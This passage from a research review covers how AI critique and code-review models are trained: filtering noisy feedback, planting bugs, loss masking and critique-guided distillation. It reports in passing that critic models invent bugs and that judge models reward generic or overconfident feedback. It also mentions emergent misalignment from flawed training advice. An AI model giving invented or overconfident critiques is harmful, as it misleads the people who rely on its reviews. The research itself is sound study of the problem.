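| ConceptRM, majority vote | 56.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 82% |
| ConceptRM, unanimous vote | 42.4% | 9.6% | 61% | 90% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet with a prompt | 71.0% | 46.4% | 65% | 54% |

Yu and colleagues prefer the unanimous vote, and they are probably right for a tool in daily use, because it rarely hides a good comment. For cleaning training data, the filter trained on raw reactions looks better, because 27% of the comments it keeps are bad, compared with 39% after the unanimous vote. It also removes more good comments, but a developer with plenty of data can accept that loss.

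The unanimous vote is lenient because a single dissenting model is enough to keep a comment. In the version guided by 100 expert labels, the vote relabelled about 70% of the rejected comments as good. Many of those comments may have been good, but the rule makes that label more likely whether or not they were.

Voting also depends on the voters making different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single judge. ConceptRM's six models start from the same base model and differ only in their training data, so they probably share many errors.

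### Using people to write and select critiques

People can judge a critique directly, though slowly. Meta trained Shepherd, a critic it built in 2023, partly on critiques by experts paid $8 an example (Wang, Yu and colleagues, *Shepherd*, 2023). Each annotator received a question, a correct answer and another answer to criticise. The guidelines showed a good and a bad critique for each type of error and explained what was wrong with the bad one. In one example, a solution gives 48/2 as 22. The good critique identifies the first step as incorrect, gives 24 and corrects the total. The bad critique is just "48/2=24", which corrects the step without explaining why. Another bad critique, "Missing steps", names the type of error but doesn't locate it.

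Wang and colleagues then removed examples that annotators had marked as too complex or whose "correct" answer contained errors. They also dropped all feedback about redundancy and inconsistency with the question because they found it unhelpful. This left 1,317 examples. Only one expert annotated each example, although the process included some quality checks.

Most of Shepherd's roughly 8,000 training examples came from Stack Exchange and Reddit, where people reply to each other's answers. Wang and colleagues kept replies that contained phrases such as "wrong", "disagree" or "indeed", and replies after which the author had edited the answer. Such an edit is a rough refinement check in which a person does the refining. A reply that called an answer wrong also needed a vote score above 2 and above the answer's score. If a reply suggested improvements to a largely correct answer, both the reply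 and the answer needed enough votes. Wang and colleagues also removed links, follow-up questions and offensive language.

Votes measure what readers liked, and readers can be wrong or enjoy a rude reply. One published training example begins "You are obviously wrong" and ends with a plea for someone to kill Internet Explorer. The reply may well have been right that the browser's next version was supposed to support the feature in question, but few people would want a tutor to learn from it.

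When people compared critiques, Shepherd nearly tied with ChatGPT, a much larger model, winning 49.6% of the time. It won 59.7% of the time against SelFee, a critic of the same size trained on 178,000 examples generated with ChatGPT. Careful selection probably helped, but the two critics' training data came from such different sources that the comparison can't isolate its effect.

### What filters favour

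A filter can raise overall precision while leaving most of the critiques of hard cases unsound. Suppose a model critiques 100 easy solutions and 100 hard ones. Its critiques are sound for 90 of the easy solutions and 20 of the hard ones, and it guesses the verdict on the rest. A filter that keeps only critiques with correct verdicts leaves 95 easy critiques, of which 5 are unsound, and 60 hard ones, of which 40 are unsound. Overall precision rises from 55% to 71%, but hard cases fall from half of the data to 39%, and two thirds of their remaining critiques are unsound.

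Human curation can also favour easy cases, for example when annotators skip questions that are too complex. Critic-RM drops pairs where Llama's judgment differs from the human label. This removes some mislabelled pairs, but also some correctly labelled ones that are hard for Llama.

Filtering feedback with a model judge can also pass the judge's biases into the training data. Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 and human annotators to rate critiques from 1 to 7, where 4 or more means the critique's verdict is correct. The annotators gave Alpaca's critiques an average below 3, while GPT-4 gave them 4.7. Alpaca is a small model that praised nearly everything. GPT-4 also rated SelFee slightly above Shepherd, while the annotators put Shepherd clearly ahead. SelFee often made generic suggestions, such as adding more examples to an answer that already had plenty, and GPT-4 routinely rewarded them with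 high ratings. A filter based on these ratings would have kept such suggestions in the training data. GPT-4 agreed more closely with the annotators when it compared two critiques side by side.

A judge model can also reject correct feedback because it lacks the relevant knowledge. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, only Shepherd found the error in an answer, while the other models called the answer correct. GPT-4 lacked the fact needed to see the error, so it gave Shepherd a low score and the others high ones. If it had been filtering training data, it would have removed the only sound critique. Today's judges get far more facts right than GPT-4 did in 2023, but they can still reject a critique that is right about something they have wrong.

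Many filters favor confident critiques. A strict verdict check deletes "I can't tell whether the second line follows" because it contains no verdict to match, even if that is the most honest answer the critic could give. A confident guess survives half the time. Shepherd's keyword search had a similar bias, since "You are obviously wrong" contains a keyword and "I think the next version may support this" doesn't. Human raters found that Shepherd gave very helpful suggestions more often than ChatGPT did, but also gave more wrong verdicts. The blunt forum replies in its training data might be part of the reason, though Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

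## Does removing flawed feedback make a model's feedback more reliable?

Removing vague comments from the training data makes a model's comments more specific. Researchers have rarely checked whether the resulting comments are true, so it is much less clear whether removing vague ones also improves accuracy.

### Cleaning code-review comments

*Too Noisy To Learn*, by Liu and colleagues, reports the most direct test. They had GPT-3.5 label every comment in the CodeReviewer training set as valid or noisy and deleted the noisy ones, which cut the set from 117,739 comments to 39,625. A more lenient filter based on Llama 3 left 87,872. They then fine-tuned two small models on each version of the set. These were CodeT5, a general model for code, and CodeReviewer, which is CodeT5 with extra training on code reviews and has the same name as the dataset.

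The table gives the models' BLEU-4 scores. These measure, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a model's comment matches the words and short phrases in the human reviewer's comment on the same code.

| Training data | Comments | CodeReviewer | CodeT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 117,739 | 5.73 | 5.19 |
| Cleaned by GPT-3.5 | 39,625 | 6.04 | 5.67 |
| Random sample | 39,625 | 5.63 | 5.20 |
| Cleaned by Llama 3 | 87,872 | 5.97 | 5.54 |
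| Random sample | 87,872 | 5.63 | 5.21 |

Cleaning changes both the quality and the number of comments, so the random samples were needed to check whether training on fewer comments changed the score by itself. Models trained on random samples scored about the same as those trained on everything, so the gain must come from which comments the filter kept. Deleting two thirds of the comments at random lowered CodeReviewer's score by only 0.10, so most of the data was redundant, and a filter could discard many good comments without lowering the score much.

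Even the best score is low, partly because two reviewers can make the same point in different words. The test set also contains noisy comments, which a good model shouldn't imitate. Cleaning the training data with GPT-3.5 raised CodeReviewer's score from 6.17 to 6.97 on 452 test comments that people had labelled valid, but lowered it from 5.41 to 5.02 on 274 noisy ones.

Two annotators also rated the CodeReviewer models' comments on 100 code changes, without knowing which model wrote each comment. Cleaning with GPT-3.5 raised the average rating for information from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and for relevance from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3. This comparison didn't include a random sample, but the BLEU results make it unlikely that the smaller dataset explains such a large improvement.

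The "information" rating measures how concrete the suggestion is, and the "relevance" rating mostly measures how clearly the comment points to a place in the code. Neither measures whether the comment is true. Liu and colleagues left out logical correctness because judging it often takes knowledge of the rest of the project.

One of their examples shows why this matters. A programmer had saved a product's reference in a variable called `$prev_ref` before the next lines replaced that reference. The model trained on all the examples wrote the comment "What is the purpose of this line?", which got the lowest rating on both scales. The model trained on the examples Llama 3 selected wrote "Why not use `$event->getRef()`?", which got 4 out of 5 for information. But that call returns the new reference, so following the suggestion would probably lose the old value the variable was meant to keep.

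The GPT-3.5 filter had little chance of catching false comments because it read only the comment and not the code. Liu and colleagues left the code out because including it lowered the filter's precision from 85% to 76%. But without the student's algebra, a filter can't detect that "You divided 13 by 3 wrongly" is false.

### What the filter threw away

The filter's waste is easy to work out from the 270 comments that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand:

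| Filter | Valid comments kept | Valid comments discarded | Noisy comments kept | Noisy comments discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63 | 109 | 11 | 87 |
| Llama 3 | 146 | 26 | 48 | 50 |

GPT-3.5 discarded 109 of the 172 valid comments, and more than half of the comments it discarded were valid. If it performed the same way on the full training set, the 39,625 comments it kept include about 34,000 valid and 6,000 noisy ones. Llama 3's larger selection would have about 66,000 valid and 22,000 noisy comments. These are rough estimates, since GPT-3.5 kept a somewhat larger share of the full set than of the sample.

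The stricter filter still produced the better model. CodeReviewer scored 4.27 for information when trained on GPT-3.5's selection and 4.08 when trained on Llama 3's, although GPT-3.5's selection had only about half as many valid comments. When there are tens of thousands of examples to spare, losing many good ones seems better than keeping many bad ones, at least when the bad ones are vague.

The filter was also fast and cheap. GPT-3.5 processed the training and validation data in 39 hours for $50, while people spending a minute on each comment would need about 2,000 hours.

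The ratings don't show which valid comments the filter removed. A short comment such as "should be private" can be clear beside the code but look vague without it, so filtering comments without the code may remove more of them from reviewers who write briefly. That would affect the trained model's style and perhaps the kinds of problem it comments on.

The filter was less precise on another sample. Centellas-Claros and colleagues used GPT-3.5 with a similar prompt on 383 comments they had labelled themselves. It kept 102, of which 76% were suitable training targets, compared with 52% of the whole sample. When they used GPT-4o-mini, 87% of the kept comments were suitable, but it kept only 45 and so discarded four fifths of the suitable ones. Describing the different kinds of unsuitable comment in the prompt made little consistent difference. Both models are old, and a current one would probably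 do better, especially if it were also given the code.

### When the comment needs more context

Of the 184 unsuitable comments that Centellas-Claros and colleagues found, 61 depend on something outside the diff, so a better judge wouldn't solve the whole problem. Giving the model more to read may make these comments suitable. The researchers suggest adding code from elsewhere in the project, earlier discussion, the project's conventions and the results of automated checks. If this worked for all 61 comments, the number of suitable ones in the sample would rise from 199 to 260. The GPT-3.5 filter would instead cut it to about 78.

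They didn't train a model to test this, so the benefit is still speculative. The finished model would also need the extra material every time someone used it, or it would go back to guessing. Longer inputs can cause problems too, as GPT-3.5's trouble with the code suggests.

More context won't help with the remaining 123 comments, which either asked for no change or were too unclear to act on. Some inputs will also be incomplete whatever the developer does. Centellas-Claros and colleagues therefore want models to be able to ask for more information or decline to comment. A model trained only on confident, complete comments has no examples of this to learn from, which is a reason to keep some examples where a reviewer asks a question.

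### Rewriting instead of removing

Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025), in *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, built a dataset called CuREV by rewriting most comments instead of deleting them. They had Llama 3.1 70B score 176,613 comments from the CodeReviewer collection for relevance, and removed the 5,895 that scored below 4 out of 10, such as "Same here etc :)". Llama then rewrote the other 97% to make them clearer, shorter and more polite without changing the message.

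The rewritten comments sounded alike, and 74% of them began with "Consider". A follow-up paper, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026), introduced a second version called CuREV+. This time Llama rewrote only the 77,824 comments it had rated as uncivil, unclear or wordy, and was given ten randomly chosen good comments as style examples for each rewrite. The other 92,894 comments kept their original wording.

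| Measure | Original | CuREV | CuREV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU score of a model trained on the comments | 7.71 | 11.26 | 11.05 |
| Comments that begin with "Consider" | – | 74% | 6% |
| Self-BLEU (lower means less repetition) | – | 0.247 | 0.143 |
| Exact code edits, from 20,000 comments | 408 | 445 | 463 |

The rise in BLEU is hard to interpret because Ben Sghaier and colleagues seem to have tested each model against comments from its own version of the dataset. If most of the reference comments begin with "Consider", a model can score higher just by beginning the same way, as the researchers themselves warn. But this can't be the main explanation for the rise, since CuREV+ has far less of this repetition and its score is almost as high.

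A more likely reason is that Llama could see the code while rewriting the comments, and often added names from it. One reviewer wrote, "why is the modifier 'package', better to change to private", and Llama's version names the variable, `booleanProperties`. The trained model can copy such names from its input, which makes the comments easier to predict. This may be a real improvement, because training on comments the model can work out from the code is better than training on ones it has to guess, but it doesn't make the comments any more likely to be right.

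The last row of the table is a fairer test, because the target is the same for every version. Ben Sghaier and colleagues gave the comments to a model that had not been trained on them and asked it to make the requested edit. It reproduced the programmer's edit slightly more often with the rewritten comments, although the rate stayed at around 2%. On a looser measure of similarity between the two edits, the score rose from 0.36 with the original comments to 0.44 with CuREV and 0.49 with CuREV+. Rewriting therefore probably makes comments easier to act on, but this test doesn't measure the feedback of a model trained on them.

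Rewriting can also make a comment sound more certain than the reviewer was. In one example, a reviewer swore about a system of IDs and asked whether an invalid one should be −1 or 0. CuREV's version tells the programmer to return 0 "to maintain consistency with standard error handling conventions". The reviewer had neither chosen 0 nor mentioned any conventions. CuREV+'s version drops both numbers and suggests a more explicit value or an exception, which the reviewer hadn't proposed either.

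This probably happened often. The prompt told Llama to keep each comment's message, yet the share of comments that Llama classed as giving instructions rose from 63% to over 90% in both versions. The share that only described something fell from 13% to 2% or less. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that the new comments scored high on similarity to the old ones, but an automatic similarity score can easily miss the difference between a question and an order. They haven't yet asked developers what they think of the rewritten comments.

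### Training on critiques that contain errors

Flawed critiques can still be valuable training data. Wang, Yue and Chen (2025), in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, had GPT-4o critique 50,000 solutions from WebInstruct, a collection of questions and answers from educational websites. They then trained three 7-billion-parameter models to write these critiques. They inspected 50 of the critiques and found about 20% inaccurate, which would mean about 10,000 flawed critiques in the training set. Because the sample was so small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 11% to 33%.

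Errors in critiques are hard to count, even for people who are looking for them. One of the flawed critiques approves a wrong solution to a quadratic equation and invents a calculation to reach the solution's answer. Wang and colleagues print a correction beside it, but the correction misses an earlier error in the solution, which gives 4ac as 238 instead of 192.64. The corrected roots are therefore wrong too.

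The table shows the models' average scores on six maths tests after training on critiques and after training on solutions. Each training set had 50,000 examples.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 | 37.4 | 37.8 |
| Unfiltered WebInstruct solutions | 16.1 | 20.2 | 35.1 |
| Solutions that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8 | 38.2 | 40.4 |
| GPT-4o's own solutions | 24.0 | 36.8 | 50.4 |
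| GPT-4o's critiques of the unfiltered solutions | 27.5 | 48.6 | 57.1 |

The critiques produced the best score with every model, even though many were flawed. But the experiment had no run with the flawed critiques removed, so it doesn't show that the flaws were harmless. Better critiques might well have helped more, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 52.0 instead of 57.1 when a weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the critiques.

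More importantly for a feedback model, these tests measure how well the models solve problems, and nobody graded the critiques they had learned to write. In the closest thing to such a test, Wang and colleagues had the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B critique its own solutions and try again, up to eight times, until it approved one. It scored 77.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which was lower than the 78.8% it scored when it just answered under the same settings.

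The model both missed errors and invented them. One problem was to count the ways to pair one of four bowls with one of four glasses. The model marked a solution with the answer 1 as correct, and marked another with the correct answer, 16, as wrong. The flawed training critiques may not have caused these faults, since the model could have been just as bad at judging its own work without them. Still, a developer who looked only at the maths scores would have thought the model was an excellent critic.

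### When wrong solutions do damage

The same table shows what happens when wrong reasoning itself becomes the target. Roughly half of the unfiltered solutions were wrong, and training on them left all three models worse than no training at all. Qwen2.5-7B suffered most, falling from 37.4 to 20.2, while the solutions that GPT-4o had judged correct left it at 38.2. Here filtering made an enormous difference. (The filtered set isn't simply the unfiltered one with the errors taken out. Wang and colleagues drew it from the whole collection, so the questions differ too, and may be easier.)

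Filtering made little difference for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already had a great deal of extra training in maths. Filtering raised its average score from 35.1 to 40.4, but most of that gain came from the two smallest tests, where it solved four more questions out of 30 and five more out of 40. On the four larger tests, its scores rose by an average of only 1.5 points, compared with 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B.

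The two Qwen models had the same average on the four larger tests before this training, about 44, so overall strength does not seem to explain why one tolerated more errors. They differed in how much maths they had already been trained on. A model that has been trained on the right methods many times may need more than 50,000 examples to lose them.

The small gap for Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also poor evidence that wrong solutions are good training data. On those four tests, the model did slightly worse after training on either set than before. Training on the filtered solutions didn't help it, so using the unfiltered ones instead made little difference. When wrong examples appear to work as well as right ones, it is worth checking whether the right ones improved the model.

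### Filtering attempts at web tasks

Web agents, which are models that carry out tasks on websites, don't write feedback, but research on them offers a fairly clean comparison of filtered and unfiltered training data. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization*, Lù and Reddy (2026) recorded Gemini 3 Pro's attempts at about 3,000 tasks. Gemini then judged whether each attempt had succeeded, using hints about the expected result that it hadn't had while doing the task. Lù and Reddy trained the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B on the attempts and tested it on 381 new tasks.

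| Training data | Attempts | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 31.0% |
| Some of the successful attempts | 715 | 37.0% |
| More of the successful attempts | 1,430 | 40.2% |
| All successful attempts | 2,322 | 41.5% |
| Successful and failed attempts | 2,999 | 37.0% |

The unfiltered set was larger and still gave a worse result, so this comparison doesn't need a random sample of equal size. Adding 677 failures cancelled the benefit of about 1,600 successes. One likely reason is that failed attempts tend to be longer, since the agent keeps trying before it gives up. They were 23% of the attempts but probably made up a larger share of the steps the model learned to imitate.

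The gap between 41.5% and 37.0% is only 17 tasks, so chance may account for part of it. Lù and Reddy also didn't check Gemini's judgments against people's, so some attempts that Gemini judged successful may have failed.

Keeping only successful attempts didn't make up for a worse source model. In an earlier experiment, Lù and Reddy trained a different small model on successful attempts by two versions of Gemini. It solved 36.2% of the tasks after learning from Gemini 3 Pro and 27.0% after learning from Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two training sets had similar numbers of steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the newer model but succeeded less often on the training tasks. Perhaps its successes were clumsier, or perhaps more of them were failures that the judge had mislabeled.

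### Why the results differ

The benefit of filtering depends heavily on how much data there is to spare. Liu and colleagues could delete two thirds of their comments at random and lose almost nothing, but the web agent needed more of its data. With only 715 successful attempts, it did no better than with the whole unfiltered set, so a filter that wrongly discarded 69% of the successes would not have helped, even if it removed every failure. GPT-3.5 discarded 63% of the valid code-review comments. A filter that discarded the same share of the web agent's successes would have left about 850 of them and brought very little benefit.

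A filter can also remove whole kinds of problem. Cai, Saeidi and Behl (2026), in *ML-AutoResearch*, collected GPT-5's attempts at 555 machine-learning research tasks, with up to 256 attempts at each. One of their filters keeps only attempts that beat a baseline solution. GPT-5 never did so on 195 tasks (35%), so this filter removes those tasks entirely. Their other filter compares each attempt with the average for the same task, which can keep the better attempts at hard tasks. A developer of a feedback model could similarly rank critiques of the same piece of work, though the best critique in a bad group may still be false.

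The arithmetic of training suggests that repeated faults do more damage than scattered ones, which may explain why cleaning worked so well for code review. The most common type of unsuitable comment that Centellas-Claros and colleagues found was a request for clarification, which made up 56 of the 184. A model can easily pick up this habit, because "What is the purpose of this line?" fits almost any code. GPT-4o's mistakes in the critique experiment may have had less in common with each other, since the questions ranged from quadratic equations to cell division, but nobody has measured this.

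Wrong solutions and wrong critiques also differ in how much of the text is bad. A ten-line solution with one mistake still has nine sound lines that can teach a model useful methods. A critique often makes only one claim. If it places the error in the division when the error is in the bracket, a model can learn little from it except its tone. So even good results from training on wrong solutions wouldn't show that a feedback model can safely learn from wrong critiques.

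Some tests can hide the benefit of removing false feedback, just as counting right answers hid the benefit of better training examples in Kawabata and Sugawara's experiment. A similar experiment on written feedback would compare models trained on all the critiques, on only the true ones, and on a random sample the same size as the true set. People would then have to check whether each model's critiques were true, which is slow and expensive. That is probably why the code-review studies didn't do it.

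## Can a bad example stay in the context without becoming a target?

Flawed work can stay in the context without becoming a target, because a critic has to read errors to learn to recognise them but doesn't have to learn to write them. If every student in the training data had expanded the bracket correctly, the tutor's comment would always be some version of "this is right", and a model could learn to write it without looking at the algebra. Including flawed work makes the right comment depend on what the student wrote.

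Flawed feedback can also stay in the context if something worth learning comes after it, such as another tutor's correction. This is riskier because a model learns how to respond to what is in its context, and can learn to respond badly.

### Planting errors for a critic to read

One easy way to get flawed work is to damage good work. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) used a program to remove, replace or add numbers and operators in correct equations for school word problems. They paired each damaged equation with a template sentence, such as "the operator in #0 is incorrect". Because the program had introduced the error, the description was accurate and nobody had to check it. They then trained a small critic model to read a problem with a damaged or intact equation and write the matching sentence, or report that there was nothing to fix.

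On a test of 500 equations, the critic's feedback was exactly right 69.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% for GPT-3.5, a far larger model given only a few examples. With the critic's help, GPT-3.5 solved 70.6% of the word problems instead of 67.1%. The critic did badly on equations with several mistakes.

To train CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert a bug into code that ChatGPT had written, describe it as if they had caught it in a review, and check that an existing critic missed it at least once in three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the code. A reward model learned to predict the rankings. Reinforcement learning then trained the critic, with the buggy code only as context, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

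Critics trained without planted bugs were worse even at finding natural ones. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because the reward model learned from noisier rankings. A contractor who has just planted a bug can easily tell which critiques found it, but without a known bug the contractors agreed less often. Planted bugs may therefore have helped mainly by making critiques easier to judge, rather than by exposing critics to errors.

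CriticGPT also invents bugs. The more problems a critique lists, the more likely it is to include the real one, and the more likely it is to include a false one. McAleese and colleagues made this trade-off adjustable. Their system generates 28 candidate critiques of a piece of code and picks the one with the highest value of

reward score + m × number of comments

Suppose one critique has two comments and a reward score of 3.0, and another has four comments and a score of 2.2. If each comment adds m to the score, the short critique wins by 3.6 to 3.4 when m is 0.3, but the long one wins by 4.2 to 4.0 when m is 0.5. Critiques selected with a higher m therefore include more real bugs and more invented ones. McAleese and colleagues don't know which value of m is best when people use the critiques to produce training data. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model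 alone and invented fewer.

Most of the training code had a planted bug, which may have contributed to the model reporting bugs that didn't exist. McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether more correct code would have helped.

The bugs that contractors planted were also more severe on average than the bugs ChatGPT made naturally, and harder for people to spot. CriticGPT still did better on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with a similar amount of training, so what it learned carried over.

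Planted errors have helped less in training models to correct themselves. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) inserted artificial errors into reasoning chains, masked them, and trained models to notice and correct them. Performance barely improved, even on simple tasks, and models that noticed their own errors often repeated them. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences between the planted errors and the ones the models make themselves. These differences may matter less for a model that critiques other people's work, but it still seems sensible to include some real errors from the kind of writer the model will review.

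### Masking part of a text

Developers can also mask a phrase inside a text that the model otherwise learns to write. In the masked version of Wang and colleagues' SLUNG ("Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate"), only the tokens labelled high-risk get weight 0 in the loss.

A model can still learn about the masked words. It represents each token it reads as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, and uses the hidden states of earlier tokens to predict later ones. Suppose one tutor writes, "You divided 13 by 3 wrongly," and a second replies, "No, the division is fine. Look at the bracket." The developer masks the first comment and trains on the second. To give "No" a high probability, the model has to detect that the first comment is false by comparing it with the algebra. Training on the reply therefore changes how the model represents the false comment without training the model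 to write it.

Keeping a bad example in the context only helps if the model trains on text that follows it. A typical code-review example is a diff followed by one comment, so masking that comment leaves no targets and has the same effect as deleting the example. Masking is more useful in conversations. A developer who trains on every tutor turn, as Petukhova and colleagues did, could give a bad early turn weight 0 and keep it as context for the better turns that follow.

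Wang and colleagues tested SLUNG on toxic text. They started with OLMo 1B, a small open model whose makers had filtered its training data heavily, and repeated the last four billion tokens of its pre-training. They replaced about 5% of those tokens with Reddit discussions that had failed the toxicity filter, and used a classifier to score each sentence for toxicity. They trained one model on all of the Reddit text in the usual way. For another, they masked the loss on every sentence that was possibly or definitely toxic. They trained a third on only the non-toxic Reddit sentences, and a control on none of the added text.

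Wang and colleagues then measured how toxic the models' continuations of 2,000 prompts were, and how well a simple classifier could separate toxic comments from others using the models' hidden states. The control's continuations were the least toxic, but it was the worst at recognising toxicity. Adding only the non-toxic sentences didn't improve recognition, which supports the idea that a model has to see bad text to recognise it. The masked model recognised toxicity better than the model trained on everything, and its continuations were much less toxic. As more toxic text was added to the training data, the masked model's own writing also became more toxic, though by much less than with ordinary training.

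The recognition test shows that the model contains information about toxicity, but not that it could write an accurate comment about a toxic post.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about fictitious authors while masking the authors' names. They then asked it questions about the authors.

| Training | Answers with an author's name | Fully correct answers | Answers with some correct information |
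|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Direct | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |

The untrained model often copied the name from the question. The masked model learned to avoid names, even though its training never penalised them, and gave answers such as "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit". But it gave about a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the model trained directly.

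Wang and colleagues didn't test feedback models. False feedback is harder to mask than names or insults, because a word like "division" is fine in most comments and wrong only beside certain pieces of algebra. Someone still has to find the false comments, using the same tools as in filtering and making the same mistakes. Mistakenly masking a sound comment does a little less damage than deleting it, because later turns can still refer to it.

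The result of masking also depends on which words the mask covers. Training on flawed medical advice can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *TAME* (2026) reports that masking a small share of the tokens in such advice cut this effect 23-fold in a Llama model and 36-fold in a Qwen model. In the Llama model, the tokens that mattered most were largely reassurances and other overconfident language. The medical statements mostly remained targets, and the model was only slightly worse at predicting them, so it probably still learned much of the bad advice. A developer who masks only the overconfident phrases in a false critique would still train the model on the false claim.

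Simple programming mistakes can undo all of this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, covers the same problem in models that use tools, where search results and other tool output appear between passages the model wrote. If the mask is wrong, the model trains to predict the search engine's output. The guide recommends building the mask piece by piece along with the text, then checking that the two have the same length, that the mask contains only zeros and ones, and that at least one token is unmasked. A mask that mixed up the student and the tutor would pass all three checks, so reading the unmasked text of a few examples is also worthwhile.

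### Using critiques as context only

Developers can also keep critiques out of the targets. Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, train a small student model with help from a larger teacher model:

1. The student answers a problem.
2. The teacher critiques the answer.
3. The teacher writes a refined answer, using the critique.
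4. The student trains on the refined answer, with the problem, its own answer and the critique as context.

After training, the student gets only the problem and answers it directly.

In one of their training examples, the task is to find the mass of a sample of nitride ions from its number of electrons. The student divides by 7 electrons per ion instead of 10, then makes the result ten times too large in the next multiplication and gets 80.33 grams. The critique explains only the first error, but the refined answer, about 5.6 grams, is right. The omission did little harm because the student wasn't trained to write the critique. If the dataset had been used to train critics, the same critique would have been a flawed target.

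Kapusuzoglu and colleagues compared this method with Critique Fine-Tuning, in which critiques are the targets. The table gives average scores on five maths tests after training on 100,000 problems from WebInstruct. (The paper prints 35.4 as the average for the untrained S1.1-3B, but its five scores average 39.7.)

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | S1.1-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 | 39.7 |
| Teacher's answers as targets | 43.7 | 41.7 |
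| Critiques as targets | 41.5 | 38.9 |
| Critiques as context, refined answers as targets | 46.9 | 46.1 |

Using critiques as context instead of as targets helped much less with another set of problems, MetaMathQA, where the Llama model scored 47.0 with critiques as context and 45.5 with them as targets.

Training on critiques also changed how the Llama model wrote. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 76.9% to 55.6% after training on critiques by GPT-4o. When the critiques were used as context instead of as the training target, the score was 76.1%. In one example, a question asked for the answer "True" or "False", but the model trained on critiques ended with a verdict, "Conclusion: right", as it had learned to do in training.

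A developer of a feedback model wants it to give verdicts, so this side effect matters less there, and some critiques have to be targets. But the same arrangement could work for teaching a model to write critiques. The context would hold a student's work, a flawed critique and an explanation of what is wrong with the critique, and the target would be a sound critique. *EnGRICH* has a similar revision step, in which a model rewrites a failed critique after reading a list of the points it missed. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained models to solve problems and didn't try this version.

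The researchers tested what share of the student answers in the context should be incorrect. They trained models on 25,000 examples with five mixes of correct and incorrect answers, using the verdict in the teacher's critique to classify each answer. An equal mix gave the best average score, 39.9, compared with 38.6 when all the answers were correct and 36.8 when all were incorrect, though these differences are fairly small. The researchers suggest that the mix teaches the model to judge whether a critique calls for a change.

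### Bad context can still do damage

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues tested whether bad critiques in the context do harm even when the refined answers are right. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on three versions of a set of about 10,000 problems, with the same student answers and refined answers but different critiques. The first version had the original critiques, the second had critiques of unrelated problems, and the third used the same generic message every time, saying the answer was incorrect and asking for a corrected solution. The table shows the share of problems solved, averaged over three training runs for each version.

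| Critiques in the context | MATH-500 (500 problems) | AMC23 (40 problems) | AIME 2024 (30 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Generic | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Irrelevant | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |
| No training | 50.6% | 22.5% | 3.3% |

Of the models trained, the one given irrelevant critiques scored lowest on all three tests, so the student was using the content of the critiques. The size of the effect is much less certain. AMC23 and AIME come from American school maths competitions and contain very few problems. The gap of more than 13 points on AMC23 amounts to about five problems, and the largest gap between the trained models on AIME is fewer than two. On a fourth, easier test, GSM8K, the three versions scored within 0.2 points of each other.

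The model trained with irrelevant critiques did worse than the untrained model on AMC23, but by fewer than two problems, and it did better on the other two tests. It's therefore hard to say that training with bad critiques was worse than no training, though the bad critiques did reduce the benefit of training.

A critique of an unrelated problem is also easier to dismiss than a false critique of the right one. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, found that plausible errors in the context do more harm than random ones. They replaced about 10% of the tokens in ordinary training text with wrong ones. In some runs the wrong tokens appeared only as targets, and the context kept the original text. In others they appeared only in the context, and the targets stayed correct. Some of the wrong tokens were random, and others came from a small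 language model that chose tokens to fit the preceding text.

Plausible errors did more damage in the context than in the targets, but random tokens did more damage in the targets. This held for three families of models, although the damage was measured as worse prediction of ordinary text, which is very different from false feedback.

Yuan and colleagues trained models on text in which plausible wrong tokens served as both context and target. Removing the loss on those tokens didn't reduce the damage, even though the researchers knew exactly where each one was. Marking the same tokens as unreliable in the input undid about 40% of the damage. Loss masking stops a model from being trained to produce an error, but the model still learns to use the error to predict what comes next.

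Making a wrong token more plausible reduced the damage it did as context when the later text fitted it, and increased the damage when the later text didn't. A reply that answers a false comment directly ("No, the division is fine") fits it in this sense, but a sound comment written as if the false one weren't there doesn't. If a developer keeps false comments in the context, direct replies are probably better targets, though nobody has tested this with feedback.

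A moderate amount of bad feedback in the context may do little harm. *REFINER* includes a second model that learns to improve a flawed equation using feedback on it. Paul and colleagues replaced some of the feedback in its training with random feedback. The model did about as well as with perfect feedback when less than half was replaced, but it learned to ignore feedback altogether when more than three quarters was replaced.

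A model trained only on perfect feedback was easier to mislead. When a quarter of the feedback it received after training was random, it performed worse than it did with the ordinary trained critic, which also made mistakes. When more than half was random, the feedback clearly hurt its performance. Paul and colleagues think the model had learned to rely on its critic.

### When a teacher follows the student's mistake

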